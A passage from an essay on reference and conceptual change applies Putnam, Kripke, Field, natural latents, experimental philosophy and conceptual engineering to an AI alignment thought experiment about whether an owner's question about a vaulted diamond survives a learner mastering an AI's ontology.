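Yudkowsky explains why knowledge alone can't settle the matter. A person who has stopped caring about warmth and a person who values moving particles are both consistent, and neither has made a factual mistake. Mastering the physics could therefore leave the learner in either position, which is a difficulty for a definition of correctness that relies on mastery alone. The advice is also only a default. Yudkowsky grants that it would be less obvious what should inherit the value if people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers along with the heat of a fire.

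### Natural latents

Putnam and Kripke explain how a word can keep its referent, but not why an AI's model should contain anything that corresponds to that referent. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions the model must. A *latent* is a variable that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin.

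Suppose the owner and the AI each have a model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The models must give the same probabilities for what $X_1$ and $X_2$ will be, but they can use entirely different latents, $\Lambda_H$ in the owner's model and $\Lambda_A$ in the AI's.

A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything the two observations have to do with each other, so that once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells us anything more about the other:

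$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

It satisfies *redundancy* if either observation is enough on its own to work out its value:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A *natural latent* satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell show that if $\Lambda_H$ is natural and $\Lambda_A$ satisfies mediation, then $\Lambda_H$ is a function of $\Lambda_A$. Anyone who knows the value of the AI's latent can in principle work out the owner's.

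Temperature is one of their examples, and it is easy to check with invented numbers. A sealed container of gas is either cold or hot, with equal probability. We take two samples from opposite ends. Each sample is in one of four detailed states: C1 and C2 occur only in cold gas, and H1 and H2 only in hot gas. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | Sample 2: C1 | Sample 2: C2 | Sample 2: H1 | Sample 2: H2 |
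|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1: C1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1: C2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1: H1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Sample 1: H2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Temperature satisfies redundancy, because either sample shows whether the gas is hot. It also satisfies mediation, because once we know the gas is cold, each sample is equally likely to be C1 or C2, whatever the other one is.

Now suppose the AI has no concept of temperature and uses a latent of its own, however strange. If some value of that latent allowed both cold and hot, there would be some chance of a cold sample 1 with a hot sample 2, because mediation makes the samples independent given that value. But the table gives every such combination a probability of zero. Each value of the AI's latent must therefore determine the temperature.

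The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias that is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The side that wins the first batch will nearly always win the second, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

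"Diamond", as the name of a material, plausibly meets the conditions. Two chips from a stone each reveal its crystal structure, and once we know the structure, the flaws in one chip tell us little about the flaws in the other. Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that minds share many concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, and separately trained neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations.

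Redundancy matters most for the owner because a concept that satisfies it can be worked out from any latent that satisfies mediation, even if the concept isn't a mediator itself. Without redundancy, this isn't guaranteed. For example, the owner might want to know whether a gas burner or an electric one heated the container, when both leave the gas equally hot. The samples contain no information about which burner was used, so an AI could predict them perfectly using temperature alone, and nobody could recover the answer from that latent. An actual AI might still keep track of the burners for some other reason, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

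The theorem has two further limits. It requires the models to agree about the observations, but the idealized learner matters most in cases where the AI predicts things that the owner can't. And a function that recovers the owner's latent is useless until someone finds it. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents must still do the hard work of figuring out which words go with which latents. The theorem therefore shows that the learner *could* answer the original question if the concept is of the right sort, but the learner might still use the word for something else.

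### Which kind did the sample fix?

The main objection to this approach is that pointing at a sample doesn't pick out a single kind. The stone on the pedestal is carbon, a crystal and a gemstone. If "diamond" meant everything of the same kind as this stone, and the kind was carbon, then pencil lead would be diamond. If the kind was crystal, table salt would be diamond, and if it was gemstone, rubies would be. Something in the speaker has to select the right kind, and it may change as the speaker learns. Philosophers who deny that meanings are in the head would then have to accept that an important part of meaning is.

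Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, answers it with the example of *Tyrannosaurus rex*. The original fossil also came from a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing. But when Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name in 1905, he specified that it was for the *species* of that fossil, and the fossil belonged to only one species. A namer can therefore use a little description to specify which kind is meant, without describing the whole kind.

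Putnam's own answer, in a passage that McDowell quotes, is that long before anyone knew the composition of water, people intended a liquid to count as water only if it had the same composition as the standard examples. The chemists who discovered that composition were acting on this existing intention. By the same reasoning, the owner always meant "diamond" to cover whatever is made of the same material as the stones in jewellers' windows, so the learner must answer according to that intention, even if some other classification now interests them more.

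McDowell doubts that a single intention could both select a particular kind and be one that Aristotle shared with modern chemists. If people only intended to describe the world as it really is, their intention wouldn't select any particular kind. If they intended to classify liquids as modern chemists do, Aristotle didn't share the intention, and Putnam wants to say that Aristotle was talking about water too. McDowell suggests, on Putnam's behalf, that people intended to explain how things behave by looking at their parts. Even that may not fit Aristotle. The historian G. E. R. Lloyd describes him boiling wine, collecting the clear, tasteless liquid that condensed, and treating it as water, although it would have contained some alcohol.

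Scientists don't have a single standard of sameness either. Ice and liquid water are the same substance in elementary chemistry but not in fluid dynamics. An AI's ontology might contain many more standards, and a learner who mastered it might come to think crystal structure is as superficial as colour.

In the owner's case, the appeal to earlier intentions seems good enough. The owner rejects fakes, would pay a gemmologist to detect them, and wouldn't care if told that a piece of glass belonged to the same kind as the diamond under some unfamiliar classification. These intentions are far more specific than any we can safely attribute to Aristotle. But if the owner's earlier intention decides which kind the question is about, the learner's answer is correct because it respects that intention, not because the learner gives it. The idealized-learner definition doesn't require the learner to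 respect that intention, or even to remember it.

LaPorte's position shows that the danger is real even if Putnam and Kripke are right about how words first get their referents. LaPorte accepts a version of their theory, but argues that research often turns up several kinds that a term could have referred to, and that scientists then choose one. LaPorte thinks biologists made "whales are not fish" true by refining the use of "fish", whereas on the usual account they discovered that whales had never been fish. A learner could likewise refine the use of "diamond" and sincerely report the change as a discovery.

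### Harm, safety and the same diamond

The reply works best where a hidden structure holds the samples together. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, describes natural kinds as classes that matter for explanation, in which deep-lying mechanisms hold the usual features together or even explain them. Gold and lemons are examples, but bachelors are not, since a definition covers the word "bachelor". Diamond is a very good example, so for the question "Is that stuff diamond?" the learner almost certainly knows more about the same thing.

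Putnam thought his account applied much more widely, to most nouns, including "pencil", because we could conceivably discover that pencils are living organisms. But he also allowed that samples might have nothing important in common below the surface. Some diseases, for example, have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms, and in such cases the surface features determine what the word applies to.

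"Harm" may well be a word of this sort. A broken leg, a stolen wallet and a ruined reputation are all harms, but nobody has found a mechanism that they share in the way that diamonds share a crystal structure. If there isn't one, the word's meaning depends on the features by which the owner recognises harm, and a new ontology could rearrange those features. When the learner calls some unfamiliar outcome harmless, nothing underlying guarantees that the word still means what the owner meant, and applying it to the new case may require a value judgment. Similarly, even if the learner knows the exact probability of every accident, whether the vault is "safe" also depends on how much risk the owner is willing to accept.

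"The same diamond" fails for another reason. From two chips we can learn what a stone is made of, but not whether it is the stone that was there yesterday. After a machine has rebuilt the stone, the vault certainly contains diamond. Whether it contains *the* diamond depends on what counts as the same one, and that depends partly on what sort of thing we have in mind. In McDowell's example, a dining table with a new leg may be the same table, but it is not the same collection of atoms. On Kripke's account, a name for the stone refers to that stone and no other, but this does not settle whether that stone survives being rebuilt.

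## The view that some questions had no single answer to preserve

The case for replacement and the reply from Putnam and Kripke share the assumption that the owner's question about the rebuilt stone had a right answer before anyone learned anything. They disagree only about whether the learner will give that answer. But perhaps the owner's concept of "the same diamond" never covered stones that a machine has taken apart and rebuilt. Then neither yes nor no was the right answer, and the learner has no original answer to preserve.

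### Newton's two masses

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that some scientific words have been in this position. His example was "mass" as Newton used it. Since Einstein, physicists have had two quantities where Newton had one. A body's *rest mass* is what someone moving along with it would measure. Its *relativistic mass* is its rest mass multiplied by

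$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ is the speed of light.

Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg passes us at 0.6 times the speed of light, or about 180 million metres per second. Its relativistic mass is its rest mass multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 1/0.8 = 1.25$, which gives 1.25 kg. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity. The body's momentum is about 225 million kilogram-metres per second, so this law holds only if "mass" means relativistic mass. Newtonians also believed that mass is the same for every observer. Someone travelling with the body would measure a relativistic mass of 1 kg where we measure 1.25 kg, so this belief is right only if "mass" means rest mass, which is 1 kg for everyone.

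Neither quantity makes both beliefs true. Newton never had to choose between the two quantities, because even for the earth in its orbit they differ by only about five parts in a billion. Field concluded that no fact settles which one Newton meant. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, we should see Newton's word as "partially referring" to both.

Kuhn had gone further than Field, who held that the old word is still connected to the modern quantities, though to more than one of them. In a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, Kuhn grants that Einstein's laws, restricted to slow bodies, yield equations that look like Newton's, but he denies that these are Newton's laws.

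Field also gave a rule for deciding which sentences containing such a word are true. An *admissible reading* assigns the word one of the things it partially refers to and keeps to it throughout the sentence. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Here are three sentences about the moving body:

| Sentence | "Mass" as relativistic mass (1.25 kg) | "Mass" as rest mass (1 kg) | Verdict |
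|---|---|---|---|
| Its mass is more than 0.5 kg | True | True | True |
| Its mass is 2 kg | False | False | False |
| Its mass is 1 kg | False | True | Neither |

On this account, the momentum law and the belief that mass is the same for every observer are each neither true nor false. Their combination is false because one of them is false on every reading of "mass", so Newton's mistake was to hold both.

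One could object that Newton meant rest mass, which is what most physicists now mean by "mass". They can keep his momentum law if they measure the distance the body covers on the ground but time it with a clock that travels with the body. That clock runs slow, which makes the velocity 1.25 times as great, so 1 kg is then the right mass. But Newton didn't distinguish between the two clocks either, so "velocity" is now ambiguous in the way "mass" was.

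Most loosely defined words don't have this problem. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to a term's definition, but argues that this imprecision doesn't normally make the term's reference indeterminate. If every plausible definition of "diamond" picks out the same stones, it doesn't matter which definition the owner had in mind.

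### The rebuilt stone

The definitions conflict on "Is the diamond still there?" when a machine has rebuilt the stone. The diamond is still there if we go by structure, but gone if we go by history. If the owner's concept allowed both readings, "the diamond is still there" is neither true nor false by Field's rule, while "there is a hard, clear stone on the pedestal" is true on both readings and "the thief left glass" is false on both. In that case, the two learners who disagreed about 10 of the 100 vault outcomes each gave a firm answer where the owner's concept didn't determine one.

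The rule still limits what a learner can say. Suppose the patient thief, who swaps a diamond's atoms for new ones over many years, puts the old atoms back together at home. The diamond is in the vault if we go by its history and at his house if we go by its atoms. Under the rule, neither location is true or false as an answer, but "the diamond is in one of the two places" is true and "it is in both" is false. A learner may give either answer alone, but it is a mistake to tell the owner that the diamond is in the vault and then tell the police that it is at the thief's house.

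Showing that a question had no single answer takes more than finding two readings of it. Field's argument works because both quantities fit Newton's use of "mass" about equally well. To show the same of the owner's question, we would have to find that nothing the owner already thought, or was disposed to say, favours one reading over the other. An owner who once refused a flawless copy of a grandmother's diamond already had a view about copies, even if nobody had ever mentioned a machine that rebuilds stones.

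### Dephlogisticated air

In a 1978 article on theoretical change, Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific term can refer to different things on different occasions. His example was Priestley's "dephlogisticated air". Priestley believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that air with its phlogiston removed supports burning unusually well. There is no phlogiston, so if the phrase means "air without its phlogiston", it refers to nothing. But Priestley also made oxygen by heating a red compound of mercury, and breathed some of it. When he described what breathing "dephlogisticated air" was like, he was referring to oxygen.

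Kitcher used the term *reference potential* for the various ways a term can get its referent. Carey, following Kuhn, thinks a historian who translates Priestley phrase by phrase loses what held Priestley's theory together. Kitcher's account is more favourable to the historian, who can say that Priestley was right about what the gas does and wrong about what it is.

A different diagnosis from Field's is that the same words can ask different questions on different occasions. Suppose the owner points at the pedestal and asks whether that diamond is still there. The next day, while reading an insurance policy that lists "one two-carat diamond", the owner asks again in the same words. The first question is about a particular stone, but for the second, a replacement of the same quality might do. Each question may have a definite answer. If so, a learner who hears only the words could miss it, and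 calling the word indeterminate would hide the mistake.

### Jade, isotopes and choices that look like discoveries

LaPorte, who argued that biologists refined "fish" when they excluded whales, makes a similar claim about jade. Chinese carvers had worked one mineral, nephrite, for thousands of years before large amounts of another, jadeite, arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. Both now count as jade. Putnam had used "jade" as an example of a word that covers two minerals because its users saw no difference between them. LaPorte replies that the Chinese could tell the new stone was different and accepted it as jade anyway. Their earlier use of the word didn't require them to, and they could have treated jadeite as an imitation.

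Other gem names show that people facing similar facts can choose differently. Ruby and sapphire turned out to be the same mineral, corundum, but jewellers still give the red stones a separate name, while "topaz" covers its mineral in every colour.

Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, connects LaPorte's cases with what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called *open texture*. In 1945 Waismann argued that however carefully we define most everyday concepts, a case might turn up that the word's meaning doesn't settle. "Mother" worked well until one woman could provide the egg and another could carry the pregnancy. Further research into the two women wouldn't tell us which of them the word had always meant. Waismann imagined a similar case in which a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

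Schloeder argues that chemists faced a real case of this kind when they discovered isotopes. In the nineteenth century, as Holden (2023) recounts, chemists treated atomic weight as a constant of each element and used it to help build the periodic table. Early in the twentieth century they found substances with different atomic weights and different radioactive properties but the same chemical behaviour, which put them in the same place in the table. Weight and chemical behaviour had always gone together, and chemists now had to decide which of the two defined an element. They chose to call such substances isotopes of one element. *What is a chemical element?* (2017) defends the opposite choice, arguing that different isotopes belong to different elements and that we should have a periodic table of isotopes.

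The obvious reply is that later speakers discover what a word meant all along. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, argues that atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus, determines what the names of elements refer to. If so, chemists who spoke of oxygen before anyone knew about protons were already referring to all atoms with eight protons, and they only learned more about oxygen when isotopes were discovered. *On the continuity of reference of the elements* (2006) objects that Hendry's case for oxygen does not extend to all the elements. It also questions whether scientists' intentions can explain which of several possible kinds a sample picks out. But one can reject Hendry's argument without accepting a radical break. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri denies that the discovery of atomic number and isotopes was a revolution in Kuhn's later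 sense, though he allows that the move from Ptolemy to Copernicus may have been one.

Hendry's reply is hard to test because a successful choice looks like a discovery afterwards. Once everyone calls jadeite jade, it is natural to say that it was jade before it reached China. A better test is whether two people who knew all the facts, including how people had used the word, could have chosen differently without either making a mistake. They apparently could have with jade, but they couldn't have with fool's gold, since people had always used "gold" in a way that allowed for convincing fakes. Isotopes are a harder case, because chemists already cared a great deal about chemical behaviour and had good reason to put it ahead of weight.

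LaPorte thinks these choices are compatible with Putnam and Kripke's account of how words first get their referents. Schloeder disagrees, and seems to be right on this point. If the first samples of an element had tied its name to a single inner structure, the name would already have applied, or failed to apply, to every isotope.

A bolder version of the reply, temporal externalism, is that later events help determine what earlier speakers referred to. On this view, jadeite may have been jade all along *because* people later decided to call it that. This doesn't help the vault's owner much, because the two learners decide differently about the rebuilt stone, and the owner's question can't have had both answers.

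### Carbon-14 and a federal definition

The word "diamond" has raised two such questions, one in a thought experiment and the other in the jewellery trade. In the thought experiment, Arbital supposes that the AI whose only goal is to make diamond has learned about neutrons and must now decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. It is also radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so a diamond made from it would slowly stop being diamond.

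Chemists have already settled that carbon-14 is called carbon. What the AI should value looks much more like a decision, because its goal dates from before it could tell carbon-14 from other carbon. Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something we should care about a great deal. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide. If we redefined "person" in terms of parts of the brain, we would answer the question without noticing that we had made a choice. In his article on rescuing values, Yudkowsky says people start with no clear rules for such cases and have to make them up by weighing arguments.

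The jewellery question concerns the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading advertising and publishes guides for jewellers. Its guides defined a diamond as a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure crystallized carbon until 2018, when the Commission dropped the word "natural". It explained that when it first used the definition, in 1956, all diamonds on the market were mined, but laboratories could now grow stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties. Sellers must still make clear that a laboratory-grown stone was not mined.

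The Commission presented this change as recognizing what the stones were. People had discovered how to make the same material in the 1950s, but nobody learned anything in 2018 that made the word "natural" in the old definition false. The Commission could have kept that definition and given the laboratory stones another name, so the change looks mostly like a decision, though one with a good factual reason behind it. An owner who took the guides literally would have had to say in 2017 that the rebuilt stone was not a diamond, and in 2019 that the same, unchanged stone was.

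### How people use "water", "gold" and "catoblepas"

If ordinary words for kinds leave such choices open, people should hesitate when hidden structure and surface features support different answers. Putnam expected people to say without hesitation that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested this in *Water is and is not H2O* with stories about water, gold and tigers. In one version, the thing on Twin Earth looked and behaved like its counterpart on Earth but had a different underlying nature. In the other, it looked different as well.

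They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Participants could say that the thing was a member of the kind, that it wasn't, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, wasn't. When only the hidden structure differed, they answered as follows:

| Kind | A member in one sense but not in another | A member | Not a member |
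|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

When the appearance differed too, between 69 and 81 percent chose the plain answer "not a member". Another 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. For things that looked right but had the wrong structure, average agreement was 4.73 that they were in a sense members and 4.39 that they were in a sense not members. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

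The setting also affected people's answers. Tobia and colleagues told some of another 456 participants about a university that had to supply water for science tests, and others about a town where residents needed approval to make a home pool. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water under the town's rule than under the university's, and the same was true of gold and tigers in similar settings. The pattern also held for genetically modified salmon, including among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

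*Ambiguous Reference* (Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, 2016) develops the idea, rooted in Kitcher's work, that words for kinds sometimes refer through their history and sometimes through a description. *Experimental Philosophy of Language* (Hansen, 2015) describes their four experiments, which used the "catoblepas", a legendary beast with a scaly back and a bull's head. Participants learned that the descriptions probably came from encounters with wildebeests. In one experiment, participants said whether catoblepas were more like rabbits, which exist, or goblins, which don't. Most favoured goblins if they had first read a neutral story about triceratops. The tendency was significantly weaker among those who had read that early scientists held many false beliefs about triceratops while still talking about the same animal. In other experiments, participants tended to agree that catoblepas are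 wildebeests but to disagree that wildebeests are catoblepas.

Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, hoped to show that Kripke and Putnam were right. They rewrote the catoblepas story and asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about the animal. Of the 53 clear answers, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals that people had misdescribed, and 23 said or implied that catoblepas had never existed. The researchers then gave two other groups one statement each to judge. In the first group, 34 of 38 people accepted that catoblepas were real animals with a false description. In the second, 33 of 40 accepted that catoblepas did not really exist. When 62 people judged both statements, half contradicted themselves.

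Nichols and colleagues would say that these people switched between two meanings. But the participants' explanations show no awareness of two meanings, and those who had to choose between the statements rated their confidence at about 8 out of 10. Devitt and Porter instead suspect the tests, because the tests use unfamiliar words and fantastical stories that people may not know how to handle. That criticism is fair for the test about the catoblepas but weaker for the one about salmon.

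The wording of the answers also matters. In an earlier study that Hansen describes, only 17 percent of participants chose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) gave 600 people similar stories with three types of question. Its results did not confirm that the words are ambiguous, and they fitted the view that hidden structure alone decides whether the words apply. The experiments give some reason to doubt that everyone shares Putnam's verdict. But they don't establish that "water" has two meanings, still less that its reference is indeterminate, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer.

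Expertise may also push people towards one reading. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople and found that chemical composition mattered to what chemists counted as water. The study compared different people, so it can't show that training changed anyone's use of the word. But if training has this effect, a learner's firm answer about a strange case may come more from what the new ontology emphasizes than from anything in the owner's question.

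### What a firm answer adds

Nichols and colleagues point out, in a passage quoted by Devitt and Porter, that "There is water in the Hoover dam" is true whether history or description fixes the reference of "water". Speakers normally don't need to settle which one does, and leaving it open does no harm. The vault's owner was in the same position as long as every diamond either stayed on its pedestal or left the building.

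If the owner's concept was indeterminate about rebuilt stones, a learner who says "yes, it's still there" has not lost the original answer, because there was none. To that extent the case for replacement is too pessimistic, because it counts every difference between the owner's concept and the learner's as a loss, including differences over questions that had no answer under the owner's concept.

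This doesn't fix the idealized-learner definition, which counts the learner's "yes" as the correct answer to the owner's question when the accurate reply is that the stone is the same diamond in one sense and not in another. The learner has decided which sense counts, and that can harm the owner. If the learner decides that a rebuilt stone is the same diamond, the AI is free to rebuild stones, and an owner who would have decided otherwise never gets to choose. A reporter that may answer "ambiguous" would at least leave that choice with the owner.

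Indeterminacy also makes a changed answer acceptable only in cases that the old concept left open. A learner who comes to count a piece of glass as the diamond has lost a definite answer, because the owner's concept excluded glass on every reading. To tell these cases apart, the learner has to know which readings the owner's concept allowed. Someone who now sees diamonds only as patterns of atoms, and has forgotten that a stone's history ever seemed to matter, will say "yes" about the rebuilt stone without realizing that they have chosen between readings.

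## The view that the question survives if its purpose does

The vault's owner presumably has a purpose in asking about the diamond. If the learner's answer fully serves that purpose, it seems pedantic to object that the meaning of "diamond" has changed. Several philosophers hold that a question can survive a change in its concepts as long as it stays on the same topic or serves the same purpose. If they are right, premise 1 of the case for replacement is false.

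ARC's miasma example gives this view some support. The hosts who ask whether miasma was present probably want to know whether their guests caught something at the party, and whether the next guests will too. Replying that miasma doesn't exist would not tell them this, but a learner who says "yes, but it was a virus" does tell them, even though the learner has given up the hosts' concept.

The view needs a test for whether a topic or purpose has stayed the same. Philosophers have proposed several in the debate about *conceptual engineering*, the deliberate improvement of concepts, mostly in reply to Strawson's objection that revising a concept changes the subject.

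### Saying the same thing

Herman Cappelen argued in 2018 that topics are coarser than meanings, so a word's meaning can shift while its topic stays the same. He uses reported speech to test whether two speakers share a topic. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, illustrates the test with two people who say that Charles is old, one meaning old for a golf player and the other old for a king. A third person can correctly report that both said Charles is old. By Cappelen's test, they said the same thing and so were talking about the same topic, although "old" had a different extension each time.

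The idealized learner passes this test easily, perhaps too easily. If the owner said last year that the diamond was in the vault, and the learner says so today but uses "diamond" in a new sense, we can still report that both said the diamond was in the vault.

Tim Sundell is one of several critics who find the test of little help. The problem, as Belleri (2021) explains in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, is that two speakers may count as saying the same thing for one reporter's purposes and different things for another's. Belleri gives the example of a journalist checking whether a prisoner was tortured. United Nations reports define torture as severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or get information. US Justice Department reports count only pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a bodily function. The prisoner's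 organs failed, so both sets of reports state that the prisoner was tortured. In one sense they agree, but they would have contradicted each other if the prisoner's organs had not failed.

The owner and the learner could be in the same position. They agree about a stone that never left its pedestal, but their agreement doesn't show what each would say about a rebuilt one.

Cappelen accepts that people can dispute whether two speakers share a topic, and that the answer depends on context. A defender could add that we should normally prefer the loose sense of "saying the same thing", because otherwise topics would change all the time. Belleri replies that some inquiries, such as one into human rights abuses, need more precision. The question about the vault surely does too, since the owner relies on the answer in cases they can't check.

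### What a concept is for

Another proposal is that a topic stays the same as long as the concept keeps its function. Sally Haslanger's example is "family", which now covers more kinds of household than it did decades ago. She argues that the concept has evolved rather than been replaced, because it still has the function of helping people think about how domestic life is organized, including intimacy, raising children and passing on property.

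Michael Prinzing goes further and holds that a concept's function makes it the concept it is. In *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, Kocurek explains that Prinzing means the concept's original purpose, not what someone happens to use it for on one occasion. To test whether a revised concept has kept its subject, we ask whether it still serves that purpose.

The difficulty is that we can describe the same job broadly or narrowly. Belleri points out that in 1952 "family" helped people in the West keep track of domestic life under laws centred on marriage between a man and a woman. By 2019 the rules had changed. The word's function has therefore changed too if those rules are part of it, but not if they are only its surroundings. Belleri thinks the evidence doesn't settle which description is right, because people's use of the word suggests that its function has stayed the same, while the changes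 in law and culture suggest that it hasn't. One could reply that the right description is the one that best fits our aims, but one would then have to explain why some aims count for more than others.

This objection is weaker in the vault case than for "family". Millions of people have used "family" for centuries, and there may be no single purpose they all shared. A question that one person asks on one day often has a definite purpose, and the vault's owner can tell us what it is.

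### Six kinds of continuity

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, doubt that any one feature keeps a topic the same. They ask what it would be useful to mean by "topic continuity", and list six things that people might want to preserve when a word changes its meaning:

- People can still use the word to communicate without misleading each other.
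- Disputes in which the word appears are still about something other than the word.
- People can still use the word to report what earlier speakers said or believed.
- The word still represents roughly what it did before.
- People can still think and talk about what mattered to earlier users.
- Competent speakers still draw the same sorts of inferences with the word.

Each of these is a matter of degree. The interests of the people in the conversation determine how much weight each one gets and how much continuity is enough to preserve the topic. Cappelen's test is close to the third item, and a concept's function is close to the fifth.

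They apply the account to a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton that resembles the idealized learner. Railton suggested using "good for a person" to mean whatever that person would want their actual self to want, if they knew nearly everything and reasoned perfectly about means and ends. Suppose people could adopt this meaning without confusion, but the word no longer guided their choices as "good" does now. People who mainly want "good" to guide their choices could then truly say that the topic had changed, while people who mainly want to discuss values smoothly could truly say that it hadn't.

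One worry is that this view gives power to people with bad interests. Someone who likes the racist inferences that a word encourages could insist that the topic is lost unless those inferences survive. McPherson and Plunkett reply that keeping the topic is one consideration among several, so a change can preserve the topic and still be a bad idea.

The more serious problem for the vault is whose interests count. McPherson and Plunkett deny that earlier users should have the final say, because those users may have been confused about what mattered in their own use of a word. That is reasonable for a public word like "good", but in the vault it could let the learner decide that the successor question continues the original one. McPherson and Plunkett don't expect their account to fit every setting, and recommend working out each time which kinds of continuity matter. When somebody needs an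 answer to act, the most important kind must be that the answer still addresses what mattered to the person who asked.

### Agreement that hides a difference

The two learners who gave different answers about the rebuilt stone agree about where every atom is and what the machine did. They differ only over whether to call the result "the diamond". By Cappelen's test they share a topic, and since one says yes and the other says no, their dispute looks like a real one. But they could keep arguing even though they have nothing left to find out.

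Philosophers call this a *merely verbal dispute*, and it can also arise between people who used a word before its meaning changed and people who use it afterwards. McPherson and Plunkett's list includes avoiding such disputes, so their account can accommodate them, though people with other interests may give the point little weight. They also observe that verbal disputes are mainly a danger while only some people have adopted the new meaning. Later the disputes stop, but people may find it harder to talk about what they once used the word to discuss. If the owner, the heirs and the insurer all mastered the AI's ontology, they might agree about the rebuilt stone because none of them still used the old meaning.

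Belleri thinks the debate has reached a stalemate. People who say that the subject has stayed the same use a loose sense of "subject", their critics use a strict one, and neither side can show that its sense is right. Belleri concludes that we may dismiss current versions of the charge of changing the subject, while remembering the practical troubles it points to. The owner has to act on a yes or a no, and so can't leave the matter unresolved as philosophers can.

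*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) argues that a deeper worry lies behind Strawson's: even if improving a concept doesn't change the subject, it may still fail to solve the original problem. The paper offers a reply on behalf of conceptual engineering, but the worry also arises in the vault example. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still there, the learner might answer that the vault contains exactly as much diamond as it did yesterday. The learner is still talking about diamond, but the owner still doesn't know whether a thief has taken the stone.

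### Better questions

Some philosophers accept that conceptual engineering changes the topic and see nothing wrong with that. On their view, a successor question may be better than the original. McPherson and Plunkett allow that changing the topic can be the goal. For example, if contempt is part of what a slur means, the people it targets may do well to reclaim the word and give it a different meaning.

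The history of heat offers a similar example from science. The Florentine Experimenters could ask which of two bodies had the greater degree of heat, but anyone who wants to understand why ice melts is better off asking separate questions about heat and temperature. An owner who masters the AI's ontology might likewise decide that "Is the diamond there?" was a clumsy question.

Whether a better question helps depends on the kind of inquiry. Belleri calls an inquiry *semantically progressive* if the people conducting it are prepared to change the meanings of their words, and *semantically conservative* if they aren't. Astronomers were conducting a progressive inquiry when they met in 2006 to decide what a planet is. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants an answer in the ordinary sense of "fish", and so does a scientist counting the fish in a lake. According to Belleri, a progressive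 inquiry remains the same inquiry because its members keep trying to answer the question they began with, even as the meanings of its words change. But some changes go too far. Someone who revises "fish" while asking whether whales are fish may have to drop the question and ask whether whales breathe through gills.

People often ask questions like the owner's because they have already decided, in the old terms, what to do in each case. They will call the police if the diamond has gone, for example, or pay an insurance claim if the policy's conditions are met. A better question may lead to better decisions in future, but answering it doesn't show which of the existing conditions has been met.

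### Three barrels of whale oil

A New York court faced this problem in December 1818. A state law required inspectors to check and brand all fish oil sold in New York, with a penalty of $25 a barrel for anyone who didn't comply. Shapiro explains in *Trying Leviathan* that the legislature was responding to reports that people were adulterating fish liver oil. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of oil from sperm whales and refused to let the inspector, James Maurice, examine them. Maurice sued for the penalty, and Judd argued in his defence that whales aren't fish.

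His main witness was Samuel Mitchill, a former US senator and a professor of natural history. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The presiding judge, Richard Riker, gave the jury instructions that favoured Judd. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish*, report that Riker told the jurors to find for Judd if they decided either that whales were not fish or that whale oil was not fish oil. The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice.

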